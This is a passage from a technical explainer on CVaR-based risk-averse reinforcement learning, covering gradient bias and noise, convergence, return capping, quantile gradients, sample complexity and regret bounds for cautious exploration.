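The estimate is biased because the agent uses the sample quantile in place of the true VaR. Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/2), so four times as many trajectories halve the bound. Their proof splits the error into two parts. The first comes from trajectories that the sample quantile wrongly includes in the tail or excludes from it, and it vanishes faster than N^(−1/2). The second comes from subtracting a slightly wrong baseline. It is at most proportional to the error in the quantile divided by α, and the quantile is hard to estimate when few returns fall near it.

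The bias can be smaller than the bound. In the normal example, the expected estimate is exactly 1 − 1/(αN) times the true gradient. It is half the true gradient when αN = 2, as in the batch of ten, and 2% too small when αN = 50. An error that only shortens the gradient step does little harm, but in a policy with many parameters the bias can also change the step's direction.

Noise is usually the larger problem. The agent in the earlier example follows policy A with probability p and policy B otherwise. Policy A crashes in 5% of episodes, for a return of −100, and policy B always returns 4. For small p, the agent's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 4 − 52p, so the gradient with respect to p is −52. The CVaR-PG formula gives the same gradient. Crashes have probability 0.05p, a weight of −104 and a score of 1/p, so the formula gives 0.05p × (−104) × (1/p) / 0.1 = −52.

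Now let p be 0.1 and N be 100. A crash then occurs in one episode out of 200, and 61% of batches contain no crashes. In those batches the ten lowest returns are all 4, so every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing. In the other 39% the estimate averages about −132, more than twice the true value. The estimate is correct on average over all batches, but no single update is close to the true value.

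A smaller α makes the gradient estimate noisier. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the estimate relies on fewer samples as the tail shrinks, while the true gradient does not shrink because dividing by α cancels the tail's small probability.

CVaR-PG also cannot use one standard method of reducing noise. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes how an ordinary policy gradient can leave out rewards earned before an action, because the return is a sum of rewards and the action cannot have caused the earlier ones. In CVaR-PG, an early reward helps determine whether the trajectory falls in the tail, so the basic estimator gives every action in a trajectory the same weight.

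### What the convergence theorem promises

Tamar and colleagues also prove that repeated updates converge. The theorem requires the return to be continuous and bounded, with a positive density at the VaR. The score must also be bounded, and the quantiles and CVaR values must change smoothly with θ. The commonly used softmax policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features, has a bounded score.

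The step sizes must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The batches must grow without limit, because a fixed batch size leaves a constant bias. Steps of 1/i and batches of (log i)⁴ trajectories are sufficient, where i is the update number. Such a batch has about 450 trajectories at the 100th update and 2,300 at the 1,000th. Under these conditions the parameters converge with probability 1 to a local optimum of CVaR within the chosen class of policies.

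The theorem doesn't establish how long convergence takes or how good the local optimum is. It also doesn't cover training with a fixed batch size, which Tamar and colleagues used in their experiments. Greenberg and colleagues use later work to bound how far the gradient remains from zero. One term in the bound shrinks as the number of updates grows, but the other, the variance of the gradient estimate divided by αN, does not shrink to zero with fixed batches. The bound also doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the gradient can be zero at a bad one.

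This can happen easily when returns are discrete. If more than a fraction α of trajectories tie at the lowest return, the threshold usually equals that return, every weight is zero and the policy stops changing. Greenberg and colleagues found that up to 90% of trajectories under CVaR-PG tied in this way in a maze task. An agent that crashes in more than a fraction α of trajectories has the same problem, since its worst trajectories are all equally bad.

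Tamar and colleagues suggest adding an arbitrarily small amount of smooth noise to discrete returns so that the theorem applies. They regard the issue as unimportant in practice and had no trouble with discrete rewards in their experiments. But the noise doesn't solve the problem of a flat tail, because the weights of tied trajectories would differ only by the noise, and negligible noise would produce a negligible gradient. Whether this matters depends on the task, since a reward for reaching a goal often produces ties on this scale and a widely varying game score rarely does.

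### Learning to play Tetris cautiously

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris, with the usual seven shapes and a board of 10 by 20 cells. They changed the scoring to create a conflict between average score and risk. Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, so clearing four lines together earned four times as much as clearing them one at a time. Games lasted at most 1,000 steps.

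The policy was a softmax over hand-designed features of the board. It depended only on the current state, although the best policy for static CVaR may also need to depend on the reward accumulated so far. Both CVaR-PG and an ordinary policy gradient started from the same parameters, which came from several rounds of ordinary training, and ran until they had roughly converged. With α = 0.05 and N = 1,000, about 50 games per batch fell in the tail.

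CVaR-PG reached a higher CVaR and a lower average score than the ordinary policy gradient. In 10,000 test games with each final policy, the CVaR-trained policy had clearly fewer very low scores. The two policies' parameters differed most in the weight on wells, columns of empty cells with filled cells on both sides. A deep well can earn 16 points when a long bar drops into it, but the stack keeps rising until the bar arrives. The CVaR-trained policy more strongly avoided building such wells.

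This is good evidence that the gradient estimate works, since the change in behaviour matches the change in objective and has an obvious explanation. It is weaker evidence about harder tasks, because the scoring deliberately rewarded caution, the policy had few parameters compared with a neural network, and both methods started from a policy that could already play. An untrained policy might have lost nearly every game with a similar score, leaving CVaR-PG little to learn from.

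A second experiment used α = 0.01 and N = 200, so αN was 2 and at most one game determined each ordinary CVaR-PG update, as in the batch of ten above. Tamar and colleagues compared ordinary CVaR-PG with a version that used importance sampling, which means sampling from a different distribution and correcting for the difference. They made bad games more common by multiplying the simulator's probability of each possible next state s′ by exp(−ωV(s′)) and rescaling. V(s′) is a rough estimate of how well the game will go from s′, and a larger ω favours worse states more strongly. They then multiplied each game's contribution by the probability of its transitions in the original simulator divided by their probability in the altered one. The threshold needs the same correction, or it would be the quantile for the altered game.

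The version with importance sampling converged more than twice as fast. The method requires a simulator whose transition probabilities an engineer can change, so an agent that learns from a physical system can't use it. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) reported no provably convergent importance-sampling method for estimating CVaR in reinforcement learning. Later work has found other ways to use the discarded trajectories.

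### Using the gradient in a constraint

A designer can also use this gradient to keep CVaR above a limit K instead of maximising it. Prashanth adds the CVaR gradient, weighted by the constraint's Lagrange multiplier λ, to the ordinary policy gradient, and after each update changes λ in proportion to K minus the estimated CVaR.

Prashanth's first algorithm runs one episode at a time and keeps a running estimate of the VaR, so it doesn't need a sorted batch. If the return is above the estimate, the estimate rises by a small step s. Otherwise it falls by s(1/α − 1). At α = 0.05, the estimate rises by s or falls by 19s, and these changes balance on average when 5% of returns are at or below the estimate. The algorithm also keeps a running average to estimate the CVaR.

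Prashanth's convergence proof requires these quantities to change at four different speeds. The VaR estimate changes fastest, followed by the CVaR estimate, the policy and then λ, so the slower quantities stay nearly constant as each faster one changes. The slowest speed limits the whole procedure. Prashanth's second algorithm estimates VaR and CVaR from batches and needs only two speeds, but its batches must keep growing, for the same reason as in unconstrained CVaR-PG. Prashanth reports no experiments with either algorithm.

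A correct batch estimator multiplies each trajectory's return by its own score, then averages the products. The pseudocode in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* instead multiplies the batch's average cost by its average score. Because the score has an expected value of zero, the expected product for a batch of m trajectories is 1/m of the true gradient of the expected cost. The survey's text gives the correct formula.

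*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) treats the threshold as one more variable to optimise. Written for returns, the problem is to find

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over θ and y of E[R] + λ ( y − E[(y − R′)⁺]/α − K )

where R′ is the return that the constraint applies to. This follows directly from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, and again the guarantee is only for a local optimum.

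The tail gradient is still noisy under a constraint. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* analyses a case in which the relative error in CVaR disappears as the tail gets smaller, but the relative error in its gradient does not. An agent may therefore detect a constraint violation accurately and still have a poor estimate of how to change its policy.

A simpler alternative is to fix λ in advance and maximise a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. Luo and colleagues do this by penalising the gap between the two. They compared nine measures of the spread of returns and found that penalties based on variance made training unstable, partly because the gradient of the variance contains squared returns. The CVaR penalty was one of two that consistently produced policies with high returns that also avoided risk across their tasks. Trajectories outside the tail still contribute to the gradient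 through the mean, so a batch with a flat tail does not stop learning altogether. However, the designer has to choose the weight by trial and error, and the method does not hold the policy's CVaR to any particular limit.

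## Reducing the number of trajectories that CVaR training needs

At α = 0.05, CVaR-PG learns from at most 5% of the agent's trajectories, and sometimes from none. Since 2022, researchers have proposed several ways to use more of the data. Each method depends on an assumption about the task or the training setup, so a method that performs best on one benchmark can fail on another.

### Three faults of CVaR-PG

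CVaR training wastes data by discarding a fraction 1 − α of its trajectories. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the worst α of outcomes would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times its former value. At α = 0.05, 20 trajectories from the tail would give a gradient estimate at least as precise as 400 ordinary ones.

CVaR-PG also fails to learn from success, because it discards the trajectories that went well, whatever the reason. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Return Capping* that a high return can come from luck or from a good action, and that good actions probably explain some of the high returns early in training.

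Greenberg and colleagues use a maze to show how CVaR-PG can fail to learn from successful trajectories. The agent receives a reward of 16 for reaching a target and loses 1 per step, for up to 32 steps. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and imposes a random penalty that averages 32. This route has the highest average return, but a longer route around the guard has the highest CVaR at α = 0.05. At the start of training, about 10% of trajectories reached the target by the long route. As CVaR-PG learned to avoid the guard, this share rose to as much as 50%. None of these trajectories was among the worst 5% of its batch, so no update reinforced the long route.

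The third fault is that the gradient vanishes when the returns in the tail are equal. After about ten updates in the maze, the worst 5% of most batches consisted of trajectories that had met neither the guard nor the target, all of which had a return of −32.

An agent rarely escapes from this state by chance. Suppose a fraction β of trajectories tie at the lowest return, with β greater than α. An update can be nonzero only if the tied trajectories happen to make up no more than α of the batch. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of this happening at least once in n updates is at most

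n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

where N is the batch size. With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the probability is about one in 80 million over a million updates. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because the share of ties in a large batch is closer to β. Starting from a policy trained on average return doesn't help in the maze either, since that policy already prefers the short route.

### Relaxing the risk level and sampling hard conditions

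Greenberg and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The first is to train with a looser risk level α′ and tighten it gradually:

α′ = max( α, 1 − (1 − α) · m / 0.8M )

Here m is the current update and M is the total number of updates. For α = 0.05, α′ starts near 1, falls to 0.525 after 40% of training, and stays at 0.05 for the last 20%. A wide tail contains good trajectories as well as bad ones, so the gradient doesn't vanish and the agent can learn from the long route.

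However, an agent with α′ near 1 is almost maximising its average return, which favours the short route. The second part therefore makes hard conditions more common. The engineer chooses conditions that training can control, such as the guard's probability and average fee. After each batch, a sampler refits the distribution of these conditions to those that accompanied the worst returns. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original distribution, so that the agent keeps seeing ordinary conditions and can estimate the threshold correctly. The other trajectories get importance-sampling weights to correct for the changed conditions.

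Greenberg and colleagues say that the sampler preserves risk aversion while α′ is high. The weights complicate this explanation, because exact weights would cancel the effect of oversampling on average, and the sampler would only reduce noise. But in their experiments they limited the weights to between 1/5 and 5. This leaves very hard conditions with more influence than they have in the original environment, and may account for part of the effect.

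In the maze, the agent learned the long route only when training used both the sampler and the schedule. With the sampler alone, training ignored successful trajectories as much as plain CVaR-PG did. The schedule alone let the agent observe the long route, but it still preferred the short one.

In a driving task with α = 0.01, the agent had to follow an erratic car that occasionally braked hard. The full method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines and avoided the collisions that a risk-neutral agent, trained on average return, occasionally had. Plain CVaR-PG had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral agent. In a third task, the agent allocated servers to user requests, and demand peaked suddenly about once in 72 episodes. Plain CVaR-PG kept eight servers running at all times, while the full method kept five and added more when a peak arrived.

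The method requires some control over the environment's randomness, but less than the earlier importance-sampling method, which altered the simulator's transition probabilities. For example, a company that collects driving data can choose to drive at dangerous hours without being able to control the traffic. The engineer must still know which conditions might matter and be able to vary them. Mead and colleagues also warn that starting from a risk-neutral objective can leave the agent stuck with a risk-neutral policy when the cautious policy is very different.

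### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

A driver on an empty highway doesn't need to be especially cautious. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, build on the idea that many tasks require caution only in some states. Their policy is a mixture:

π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a | s)

The risk-neutral policy πⁿ learns from every stored trajectory, using an algorithm designed for fixed data sets. CVaR-PG trains the adjustable policy π′ and the weight w(s), which determines how often the agent follows π′ in each state. The risk-neutral policy also raises returns early in training, which makes a flat tail less likely.

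In a small version of the maze, the long, cautious route differs from the risk-neutral policy mainly at the starting square. After training, w was high near the start and much lower farther away, as expected. The mixture learned the long route, while CVaR-PG did not. However, Luo and colleagues gave the mixture the optimal risk-neutral policy in advance, so this test doesn't show how much data the mixture needs to learn both of its parts.

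In the other tasks, the agent learned both parts of the mixture. One was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land without crashing. Landing on the right added a random reward with mean zero and standard deviation 100, so a cautious agent should land on the left. The mixture ended with about the same average return as a risk-neutral agent but landed on the left more often. With two simulated walking robots, the mixture moved away from a region of noisy rewards, while CVaR-PG stayed near the starting point.

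The robot results are hard to interpret. Luo and Delage left these two robots out of their 2026 comparison because policies could get high returns by moving around near the start, which makes it unclear what risk-averse behaviour would look like. The mixture also depends heavily on its central assumption. Mead and colleagues tested it on a version of Lunar Lander in which landing on the right gave 70 more reward on average, so that risk-neutral and cautious policies would behave in opposite ways. The mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy.

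### Capping returns instead of discarding trajectories

Mead and colleagues keep every trajectory but reduce any return above a cap C to C. The agent then maximises an ordinary average, E[min(R, C)]. The table shows the earlier batch of ten trajectories with a cap of 3. The capped returns average −0.6, and each trajectory's factor is its capped return minus this average, divided by ten.

| Return | −20 | −8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
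|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped return | −20 | −8 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Factor on the score | −1.94 | −0.74 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

All ten trajectories now affect the update, whereas CVaR-PG at α = 0.2 used only the worst one. The update makes eight of them more likely. The trajectory that returned 12 gets no more credit than the one that returned 3, so the agent gains nothing by taking risks to get a return above the cap.

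The right cap is the VaR of the policy with the highest CVaR. Call this value q\*. The average of a random quantity is the integral of its quantiles, so for any policy

E[min(R, q\*)] = ∫₀^α min(VaR(u), q\*) du + ∫_α^1 min(VaR(u), q\*) du

The first integral is at most ∫₀^α VaR(u) du, which is α times the policy's CVaR and so at most α times the best achievable CVaR. The second integral is at most (1 − α)q\*, because its integrand never exceeds q\*.

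The CVaR-optimal policy reaches both limits, because the cap doesn't change its quantiles below level α, which are at most q\*, and sets those above level α, which are at least q\*, to q\*. Any other policy that maximises the capped average must also reach both limits, and reaching the first gives it the best achievable CVaR. A cap of q\* therefore never leads to a policy with a worse CVaR, provided the agent finds the true maximum.

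Capping is closely related to the older method of choosing a target and minimising the average shortfall below it. Since min(R, C) = C − (C − R)⁺, a policy that maximises the average capped return also minimises the average shortfall below C.

If C equals the current policy's VaR, the expected gradient of the capped return is α times the gradient of CVaR, so capping alone doesn't change the expected direction of the update. But it lets the agent treat the problem as ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent can again subtract any baseline, including a learned estimate of each state's value, to reduce noise. It can also keep the cap above the current VaR, so that more of the good trajectories stand out from the bad ones.

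### Rewarding each step and moving the cap

A single capped return at the end of an episode would not show which actions earned it. Mead and colleagues therefore replace each reward with the change in the capped running total:

new reward at step t = min(Rₜ, C) − min(Rₜ₋₁, C)

where Rₜ is the total reward up to step t. Suppose the cap is 3 and the rewards are 2, 4, −5 and 1. The running totals are 2, 6, 1 and 2, and the capped totals are 2, 3, 1 and 2. The new rewards are therefore 2, 1, −2 and 1, which add up to 2, the capped return of the episode. The loss of 5 counts as a loss of only 2 because the agent was 3 above the cap. Mead and colleagues also add the running total to the agent's state.

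The optimal policy's VaR is usually unknown, so the agent estimates it during training. After each batch, it moves the cap part of the way towards the current policy's VaR:

C ← C + η (VaR − C)

The step size η was between 0.2 and 0.8 in the experiments. With C = 3, η = 0.2 and a sample VaR of −8, the cap falls to 0.8. If the result is below a fixed minimum, the agent uses the minimum instead.

The minimum is necessary because capping alone doesn't remove the third fault. If 90% of trajectories return −32 and the cap is also −32, every capped return is −32 and the gradient is zero. The minimum should not exceed q\*. The CVaR of any policy meets this condition because it is at most the best achievable CVaR, which is at most q\*. Mead and colleagues suggest a value slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

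The proof assumes that the cap is already correct and doesn't show that these updates will reach it. They can fail in the two-step gamble described earlier, where the best plan at α = 0.5 is to bet only after a loss and the correct cap is 2. If the cap is below 0, never betting has a higher average capped return than the best plan. Its VaR is −10, so the updates lower the cap further. The best achievable CVaR is −9, so every minimum cap that Mead and colleagues' rule guarantees to be safe is too low to prevent this. Starting from a cap of 10 works, because the best plan already maximises the average capped return and the cap then falls to 2.

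### How return capping performed

Mead and colleagues compared return capping with two versions of the CVaR gradient, plain CVaR-PG and CVaR-PPO. CVaR-PPO applied proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy, to the worst fraction α of trajectories. Return capping also used PPO, so CVaR-PPO is the more informative comparison. All methods took the same number of steps in the environment.

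In the first task, a gambler starts with 16 tokens and places six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time maximises the average return but often loses all the tokens. With α = 0.2, return capping achieved the highest CVaR. CVaR-PG learned to bet nothing, which gave a CVaR of about zero, although cautious betting gives a higher CVaR.

In the second task, a car chose among roads with different distributions of delay, and α was 0.05. In the main plot, CVaR-PPO performed about as well as return capping, and CVaR-PG took much longer to converge. But Mead and colleagues left two of the eight CVaR-PPO runs out of this plot to show a more representative baseline, because those runs never learned to reach the goal. CVaR-PPO's average was much worse in an appendix that included them, so the main plot understates how much more reliable return capping was.

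The clearest difference came in the continuous version of the guarded maze. Mead and colleagues made it harder by charging for every step instead of only the first 32. Under the original rule, wandering around had a higher CVaR than taking the short route, which kept CVaR-trained agents away from the guard. The new rule removed this protection. Each method had six runs at α = 0.05:

| Method | Took the safe route | Took the short route | Never learned to reach the target |
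|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| CVaR-PG | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Six runs is a small sample, but if return capping and CVaR-PPO were equally reliable, a difference this large in favour of return capping would occur only about 3% of the time. In a discrete maze with α = 0.2, both methods consistently found the safe route, but return capping needed only about half as many steps.

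The minimum cap had a large effect in both mazes. The worst choice was the value that the theory recommends, the optimal policy's VaR, with which agents settled on the short route. Mead and colleagues explain that the safe route is about twice as long and therefore harder to discover. Under a low cap, route length at first makes no difference to the agent's objective as long as the return stays above the cap, so the agent has time to find the safe route.

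In Lunar Lander, however, a minimum cap based on a conservative policy did not work consistently, so Mead and colleagues used the CVaR of a trained risk-neutral policy, which took 400,000 additional steps to obtain. With this cap, the agent learned to land on the left without becoming too cautious. CVaR-PPO also landed on the left but stayed overly conservative, and CVaR-PG never found a successful policy. An engineer with a new task may therefore have to try several caps, which uses up some of the data that the method saves.

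### Predicting the tail

In 2024, Kim and Min proposed another way to use every trajectory. As Luo and Delage describe it, a network uses the state and the reward so far to predict the probability that the current trajectory will end in the tail. The agent multiplies each reward by this probability, so a reward of 5 counts as 1 if the trajectory has a 20% chance of ending in the tail. The method depends on the quality of these predictions, and the network must update them as the policy changes.

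Luo and Delage themselves add a second gradient to CVaR-PG. CVaR is the average of VaR(β) over all levels β between 0 and α, so they maximise

(1 − ω) CVaR(α) + ω · average of VaR(β) for β from 0 to α

The two terms are equal, so the weight ω affects how the agent learns but not which policy is best. The agent can learn the second term from every transition because VaR, unlike CVaR, has a valid step-by-step recursion.

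A network learns the quantiles of the remaining return from each state. At the start of a trajectory, the agent draws a level β between 0 and α and looks up the β-quantile of the return. Suppose this quantile is 2 and the first reward is 3. Without discounting, the rest of the trajectory then has to return at least −1 for the total to reach 2. If −1 is the 30% quantile of the next state's remaining return, the agent continues at level 0.3.

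In the simplest version, an action's credit is the current level minus the probability that the return falls short of the quantile. At level 0.3, an action with a 20% chance of falling short gets +0.1, and one with a 50% chance gets −0.2. Good trajectories also contribute to this calculation, which reduces the blindness to success.

Luo and Delage have no proof that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point. They note that ω can shrink to zero during training, in which case the final stage is plain CVaR-PG and has that method's convergence guarantee.

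### What the 2026 comparison changes

Luo and Delage compared these methods on three tasks, with ten runs each and 20 trajectories per update. They left out Greenberg and colleagues' method because it requires control of the environment. In the inverted pendulum task, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and part of the track adds noise to the reward.

| Method | Maze, α = 0.1 | Lunar Lander, α = 0.2 | Inverted pendulum, α = 0.2 |
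|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR-PG | failed | learned slowly | cautious, but learned slowly |
| Predicted tail membership | improved, then failed | failed | high return, but often in the noisy region |
| Mixture policy | not tested | slightly better than CVaR-PG | faster than CVaR-PG, slower than the others |
| Return capping | high return, but not always the safe route | high return, but not always on the left | high return, but often in the noisy region |
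| Quantile gradients | safe route in a stable way | almost always on the left, highest CVaR | high return and cautious |

Quantile gradients now rank first instead of return capping. Return capping still reached high returns much faster than CVaR-PG in Lunar Lander, but it was less consistently cautious than in Mead and colleagues' experiments. The mixture policy, which had looked strong in 2024, was only slightly better than CVaR-PG in Lunar Lander.

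The new ranking is less certain for return capping than for the other methods. Luo and Delage write that return capping requires the optimal policy's VaR and that this value is available in the maze. This suggests that they set the cap at that value, which is close to the setting that Mead and colleagues found worst in mazes. Luo and Delage also removed the part of PPO that reuses data, so that every method would use the same basic gradient. This makes the comparison more even, but it means they didn't test return capping in the form that performed best.

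The small batches put CVaR-PG at a disadvantage because, with α = 0.1 and 20 trajectories, at most one trajectory determines each update. The noise in Lunar Lander and the pendulum task also has a mean of zero, so an agent can avoid it without giving up any average reward. Mead and colleagues added their bonus of 70 for this reason. Of Luo and Delage's three tasks, only the maze requires the agent to give up average return for safety. Nobody has yet compared quantile gradients with a well-tuned version of return capping on such a task.

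### Using each transition for every target

Without discounting, return capping gives the same reward at each step as the reward redistribution method of Muni and colleagues, which rewards the agent for reducing its shortfall below a target. Their method learns the best action for every target, while return capping searches for one correct cap.

The target doesn't affect how the environment behaves, so once the agent has observed a transition and its reward, it can calculate the next target for every possible current target. One transition therefore updates the whole grid of targets, which had 5,000 values in the experiments.

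Muni and colleagues tested the method on a small map where a robot had to reach a goal without entering craters. The learned values came close to the exact solution after about 50,000 training iterations. At low α, the robot took a longer route, entered fewer craters and had a higher CVaR than under a risk-neutral policy. They didn't compare their method with other CVaR methods, so the results don't affect the ranking above. They also used tables instead of neural networks.

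Rounding the targets to a grid can cause larger errors in CVaR as α falls. If Δ is the distance between grid values, the error is guaranteed to be at most γΔ / ((1 − γ)α). With γ = 0.9, this bound is 9Δ at α = 1 and 900Δ at α = 0.01, so a cautious agent may need a much finer grid.

### How the cost grows as α shrinks

The experiments above show which methods use less data, but not how much data a task requires. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) studies this question for an agent with a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action. The agent samples each state-action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities and plans as if the estimates were correct. The results are for iterated CVaR, so they don't directly cover the static CVaR that the other methods optimise.

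For S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of the best is at most about

SA / ( ε² (1 − γ)⁶ α² )

leaving out constants and logarithms. Halving α makes the bound four times as large. At α = 0.05 it is 400 times as large as at α = 1, and at α = 0.01 it is 10,000 times as large.

The bound covers the hardest possible problem and is far too large to use for planning an experiment. For 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and ε = 1, where the highest possible return is 10, the full formula gives more than 10¹⁴ samples.

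Mortensen and Talebi also state that 1/α² is the correct rate, which would mean that no algorithm can do better. This is hard to reconcile with a simpler calculation. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, an estimate of CVaR for one state and action averages terms of the form (y − V)⁺/α, where V is the value of the next state. At the best y, these terms are nonzero in at most a fraction α of samples and no larger than H/α, where H is the range of V. Their variance is therefore at most H²/α, so the number of samples needed for a given accuracy should grow as 1/α. Planning over many steps multiplies the error by a factor that depends on γ but not on α. On this reasoning, training at α = 0.05 would need about 20 times as many samples as risk-neutral training, instead of 400 times as many.

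Under either rate, the number of samples needed grows without limit as α approaches 0. Mortensen and Talebi prove that no finite number of samples is enough for a class of risk measures that includes the worst case. An outcome can be too rare to appear in any given number of samples and still determine the worst-case value.

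## Limiting harm while the agent is still exploring

Maximising CVaR does not make training itself safe, because the objective describes the policy the agent should learn. During training, the agent still has to find out which policies have bad tails.

In the earlier example, policy B always returns 4, while policy A returns 10 except in the 5% of episodes where it crashes and returns −100, which gives it a CVaR of −45 at α = 0.1. An agent that knows none of this could try each policy once and then always run the one with the higher sample CVaR. It would run A until the first crash, which comes after 20 episodes on average. If that crash comes within the first 183 runs of A, it pulls A's sample CVaR below 4, so the agent switches to B permanently and never crashes again.

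One crash may be acceptable, but the agent crashes again for every dangerous option it doesn't know about. This simple rule can also be too cautious. If A crashed in only 0.1% of episodes, its CVaR would be 8.9, more than twice B's. The agent would still have about a 17% chance of crashing within its first 183 runs, and if it did, it would never choose A again. To reliably find the option with the best CVaR, an agent has to retry options that have already led to a crash.

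### Acting on an optimistic tail

Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, built an agent that does this systematically. It judges each rarely tried action by the best distribution of returns that the data leave plausible. Let F(x) be the estimated probability that the return is at most x, and let n be the number of times the agent has tried the action in the current state. The agent lowers the whole curve:

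F⁺(x) = max( F(x) − c/√n, 0 ) for every x below the highest possible return

The method moves probability from the worst outcomes to the highest possible return. The agent then picks the action with the highest CVaR under the shifted distribution. The size of the shift comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far an empirical distribution is likely to be from the true one. In continuous problems, where the agent rarely sees the same state twice, a second model estimates how familiar each state and action is, and this estimate replaces the visit count n.

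Suppose c = 1 and the agent has run A 100 times, with five crashes. The estimated crash probability is 0.05 and the shift is 0.1, so the shifted distribution gives crashes zero probability and A's optimistic CVaR is 10. It does not fall below 4 until the agent has run A about 504 times and crashed about 25 times. The agent that followed its sample CVaR stopped after one crash. Optimism therefore leads to about 24 more crashes here, but it keeps the agent from abandoning a good option after one unlucky episode.

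Keramati and colleagues proved that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, a large enough c makes the CVaR estimates for any fixed policy optimistic with high probability. They did not prove that the agent finds the best policy. The agent also chooses each action by its CVaR, and Lim and Malik later showed that this rule optimises neither static nor iterated CVaR.

In simulations at α = 0.25, the agent learned much faster than agents that explored with random actions. In one task, a chain of 25 states, the agent has to decline to replace a machine 24 times before it reaches the best choice. An agent acting entirely at random would get there about once in 17 million episodes. Keramati and colleagues also simulated insulin dosing for patients with type 1 diabetes, tuning the method on one patient and testing it on three others. Compared with ε-greedy exploration, it reduced the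 share of training episodes with severely high or low blood sugar from 11.2% to 4.2% in the first test patient, from 2.3% to 1.4% in the second and from 3.3% to 1.7% in the third.

These reductions are consistent with the example of A and B. An ε-greedy agent keeps giving random doses regardless of what it has learned, so it is a weak standard for safety, and the optimistic agent reached a good policy sooner. Keramati and colleagues call the reduction a side benefit. They distinguish their goal from safe exploration and recommend the method for outcomes that are "undesirable but not catastrophic". Brunskill (2019), a co-author, wrote in slides for a talk on the work that the method gives no guarantee on the return of each episode and does not suit extremely high stakes.

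### What a bound on regret promises

Regret is a standard measure of what learning costs. For CVaR, it adds up the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of each policy that the agent runs during K training episodes:

Regret(K) = Σₖ [ CVaR\* − CVaR(πₖ) ]

Each run of A adds 4 − (−45) = 49, whether or not it crashes, so the 504 runs above add about 24,700.

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, write that low regret of this kind "guarantees safe exploration". Regret reflects risk during training better than the final policy's CVaR does, because it includes every policy used during training. The strength of this guarantee depends on the size of the regret bound.

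Their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, is also optimistic. It adds the accumulated reward to the state, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method, and estimates the average shortfall below each target. It then subtracts a bonus that is larger for actions the agent has tried less often, which gives an LCB on the shortfall. Because a low shortfall means a high CVaR, this steers the agent toward those actions, whereas an LCB on the return would steer it away from them.

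Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the problem has N state-action pairs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Wang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below √(NK/α) over K episodes, and that their own algorithm's regret stays below √(NK)/α. At α = 0.05, the lower bound is about 4.5 times the risk-neutral figure of √(NK), and the upper bound is 20 times that figure. They closed the gap between the bounds only for continuous returns whose density is above some minimum everywhere.

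The lower bound comes from comparing options that either succeed, for a return of 1, or fail, for a return of 0. An option that fails with probability α has a CVaR of 0, because the worst fraction α of its outcomes are all failures. For a CVaR of g, the failure probability must be lower by αg. Telling the two options apart takes roughly 1/(αg²) trials. About a fraction α of these trials fail, so the agent sees about 1/g² failures whatever the risk level α. With g = 0.1, it needs about 2,000 trials at α = 0.05 and about 10,000 at α = 0.01, and sees about 100 failures in both cases.

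Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, showed that the same algorithm achieves the lower rate for all return distributions. The main step is to show that, apart from estimation error, the variance of the shortfall is at most α, whereas Wang and colleagues had used a bound of 1 in the general case. The algorithm chooses the target y that maximises y minus the estimated shortfall divided by α. A target of 0 has no shortfall and scores 0, so the chosen target must score at least 0. Its estimated shortfall is therefore at most αy, which is at most α. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is never larger than its mean, so the same bound applies to the variance.

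At this rate, the average regret per episode falls below ε after about N/(αε²) episodes. The number of episodes therefore grows as 1/α, which matches the simple calculation for iterated CVaR above rather than Mortensen and Talebi's 1/α². However, Chen's result is for static CVaR.

The bound is an extremely weak safety guarantee. Chen's full formula also contains terms that grow as 1/α and dominate for a long time. Regret can never exceed K, because the returns lie between 0 and 1, but with ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the bound is larger than K until about three trillion episodes have passed. Until then, it would hold even if every episode went as badly as possible. The algorithm probably does far better than its worst-case bound, but the theorem gives no protection in the first thousand episodes, when the agent has the least data.

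### Limiting the cost or the probability of failure

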